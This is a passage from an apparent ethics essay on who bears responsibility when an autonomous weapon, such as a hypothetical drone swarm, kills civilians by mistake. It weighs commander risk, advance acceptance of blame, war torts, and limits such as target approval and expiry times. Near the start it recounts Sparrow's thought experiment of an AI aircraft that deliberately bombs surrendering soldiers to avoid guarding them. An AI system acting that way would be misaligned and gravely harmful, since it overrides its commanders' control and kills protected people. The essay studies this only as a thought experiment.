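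*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the argument to war. It imagined an aircraft with a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps to avoid having to guard them. The programmers may have warned that it could choose wrong targets, and they no longer control what it has learned. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are not mature enough to bear the blame.

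Human Rights Watch made a legal version of this argument. Criminal law requires intent or knowledge, command responsibility requires a guilty subordinate, and immunity blocks most civil suits. A weapon could therefore carry out several unlawful acts before any commander had enough warning to be liable. Human Rights Watch concluded that states should ban fully autonomous weapons.

Sparrow's argument applies less well to Tan's swarm than to the imagined aircraft. Sparrow conceded that existing autonomous weapons were like long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Mistaking an excavator for a tank is much more like a stray shell than a decision to kill prisoners. Human Rights Watch's version does apply to the swarm, because it depends on gaps in the law rather than on how independent the machine is.

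### Responsibility for taking the risk

The most direct reply is that someone could foresee or control the attack. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes when working on its own. *Warfare* (2026) likewise considers the person who chose to use the weapon a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but concedes that blaming that person can seem unfair when the weapon acts unpredictably.

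This reply works if the commander is responsible for the risk rather than for hitting the particular lorry. A commander does not need a guarantee against errors, though Matthias dismissed statistics for not providing one. An artillery officer has no such guarantee either. Sending the swarm when there is an 87 percent risk that it will hit at least one civilian vehicle is a serious wrong, even if nobody knows which vehicle it will be. If nobody has measured the risk, the commander can at least know that, which is a good reason not to send the swarm.

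At a 2 percent risk, the commander may have done nothing wrong, even though the two people in the cab would still be dead. Human soldiers have long caused such deaths too. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the idea that mistakes in war, with or without AI, will always leave gaps in accountability. She is right that the gaps are not always inevitable, since states can change the law and the way they investigate. But there will still be some accidents for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.

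The reply also fails if careful tests produced the wrong error rate. Suppose the reviewers measured an error rate of 0.01 percent for civilian vehicles, but the low sun that evening raised it to 1 percent, which nobody could reasonably have expected. The commander would have believed that the risk was 2 percent when it was 87 percent. Moral blame would then be hard to assign, and criminal guilt even harder. Knowing that machines can err cannot be enough for a conviction, because soldiers can err too, and every commander would then be guilty in advance.

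### Accepting responsibility in advance

A senior person could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever the swarm does, even if nobody could have predicted it. This assumes that people can fairly answer for things they could not foresee or control. A minister who resigns over a subordinate's mistake acts on a similar idea.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes taking responsibility for a mistake in Afghanistan in 2009. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers and authorised them to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that it had been "my decision and my responsibility". This was admirable, but Ramos had made the decision, whereas somebody who signs for the swarm in advance agrees to answer for decisions that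 no person will make.

Advance acceptance can work for some kinds of responsibility, but not for criminal guilt. The person who signed has at least agreed that they may have to explain the strike to the families, arrange compensation, order an inquiry or lose their job. A signature does not show that a colonel intended to kill the driver or accepted a serious risk of doing so, and imprisoning the colonel anyway would be the injustice that Sparrow wanted to avoid.

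The person who signs for the swarm should have the power to ground it, because the prospect of answering for it then gives them a reason to check the tests. A lieutenant under orders can hardly refuse to sign and may become a convenient scapegoat.

### War torts

A tort is a wrong for which the person or body responsible owes compensation, whether or not anybody has committed a crime. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for certain harms in war. The state could then be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, even though nobody may be guilty of a crime. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) goes beyond existing state responsibility by including lawful acts that harm civilians by accident. The families in the lorry could therefore get compensation even if the brigade had taken every precaution.

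Making the state pay for every wrongly attacked vehicle is the best of these answers for victims, because they would not need to prove what the commander was thinking or find the engineer who chose the training pictures. It would also give the state a financial reason to buy more accurate software, although a rich state might treat the payments as another cost of war.

Human Rights Watch rejected compensation without proof of fault as an answer to the gap in responsibility, because it would not punish those responsible for grave harm, deter further harm or show that justice had been done. This objection is strong when somebody was reckless, since a state should not be able to pay to spare an officer a trial, but it is weaker when nobody was at fault, because there is nobody to punish. Sparrow thought that relatives should learn who was responsible for a death and why it happened. Compensation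 alone would not give them this information, so a war-torts system would also need a public investigation.

The reply refutes the claim that nobody can be held responsible for such deaths, provided that responsibility can fall on a state, but it is still only a proposal. No international court awards damages for war torts, and states have shown little interest in giving foreign civilians a new right to claim against them. Until they create that right, the family of a driver killed without any breach of law will receive compensation only if the state pays voluntarily.

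### Three changes to the swarm

Most of these questions would be easier to answer if the brigade had limited what the swarm could do after the tanks scattered. The table shows the effect of three limits, using the same 1 percent error rate. It assumes that the smaller area contains eight civilian vehicles, and that an operator who must approve each target catches three out of four mistakes.

| Version of the attack | Average number of civilian vehicles hit | Chance of hitting at least one |
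|---|---|---|
| Search of the whole area | 2 | 87% |
| Search of an area of two by two kilometres | 0.08 | 8% |
| Approval expires before the swarm arrives | 0 | 0% |
| Operator must approve each target | 0.5 | 39% |

With the tighter area, the brigade misses tanks that have driven further away, but the commander can show why the remaining risk was reasonable, and a strike on a lorry inside the area would be much harder to call reckless. If the swarm hit a lorry outside the area, investigators would have to find out why the boundary failed, so they would look at the developer and the testers.

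An expiry time on the approval limits how old the sighting can be when the swarm attacks. A tank that drives at 20 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 3.3 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 35 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area is 314 square kilometres. If the sighting is 20 minutes old at launch, the flight takes 10 minutes, and the approval expires when the sighting is 25 minutes old, the swarm turns back halfway. The brigade then has to look again, so whoever orders a new attack has current information. An operator who overrides the expiry time instead makes a new decision and must answer for it.

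A required call back makes the swarm stop and request approval when it can no longer find the formation. If the operator approves a strike on the lorry, a person has selected the target, and a court can examine what that person knew and intended. As with targeting software, this is an improvement only if the operator has enough time. If about ten requests arrive within thirty seconds, the operator has about three seconds for each, and may take the blame for a target that the software had in practice selected. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position.

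Someone must also decide what the swarm does if jamming prevents it from calling back. If it goes home, the enemy can save its tanks with a jammer, but if it keeps searching alone, the risk rises from 39 percent back to 87 percent. A commander who knows these figures and sets the swarm before launch to keep searching has accepted that risk, and can't claim afterwards that nobody planned for the swarm to hunt alone.
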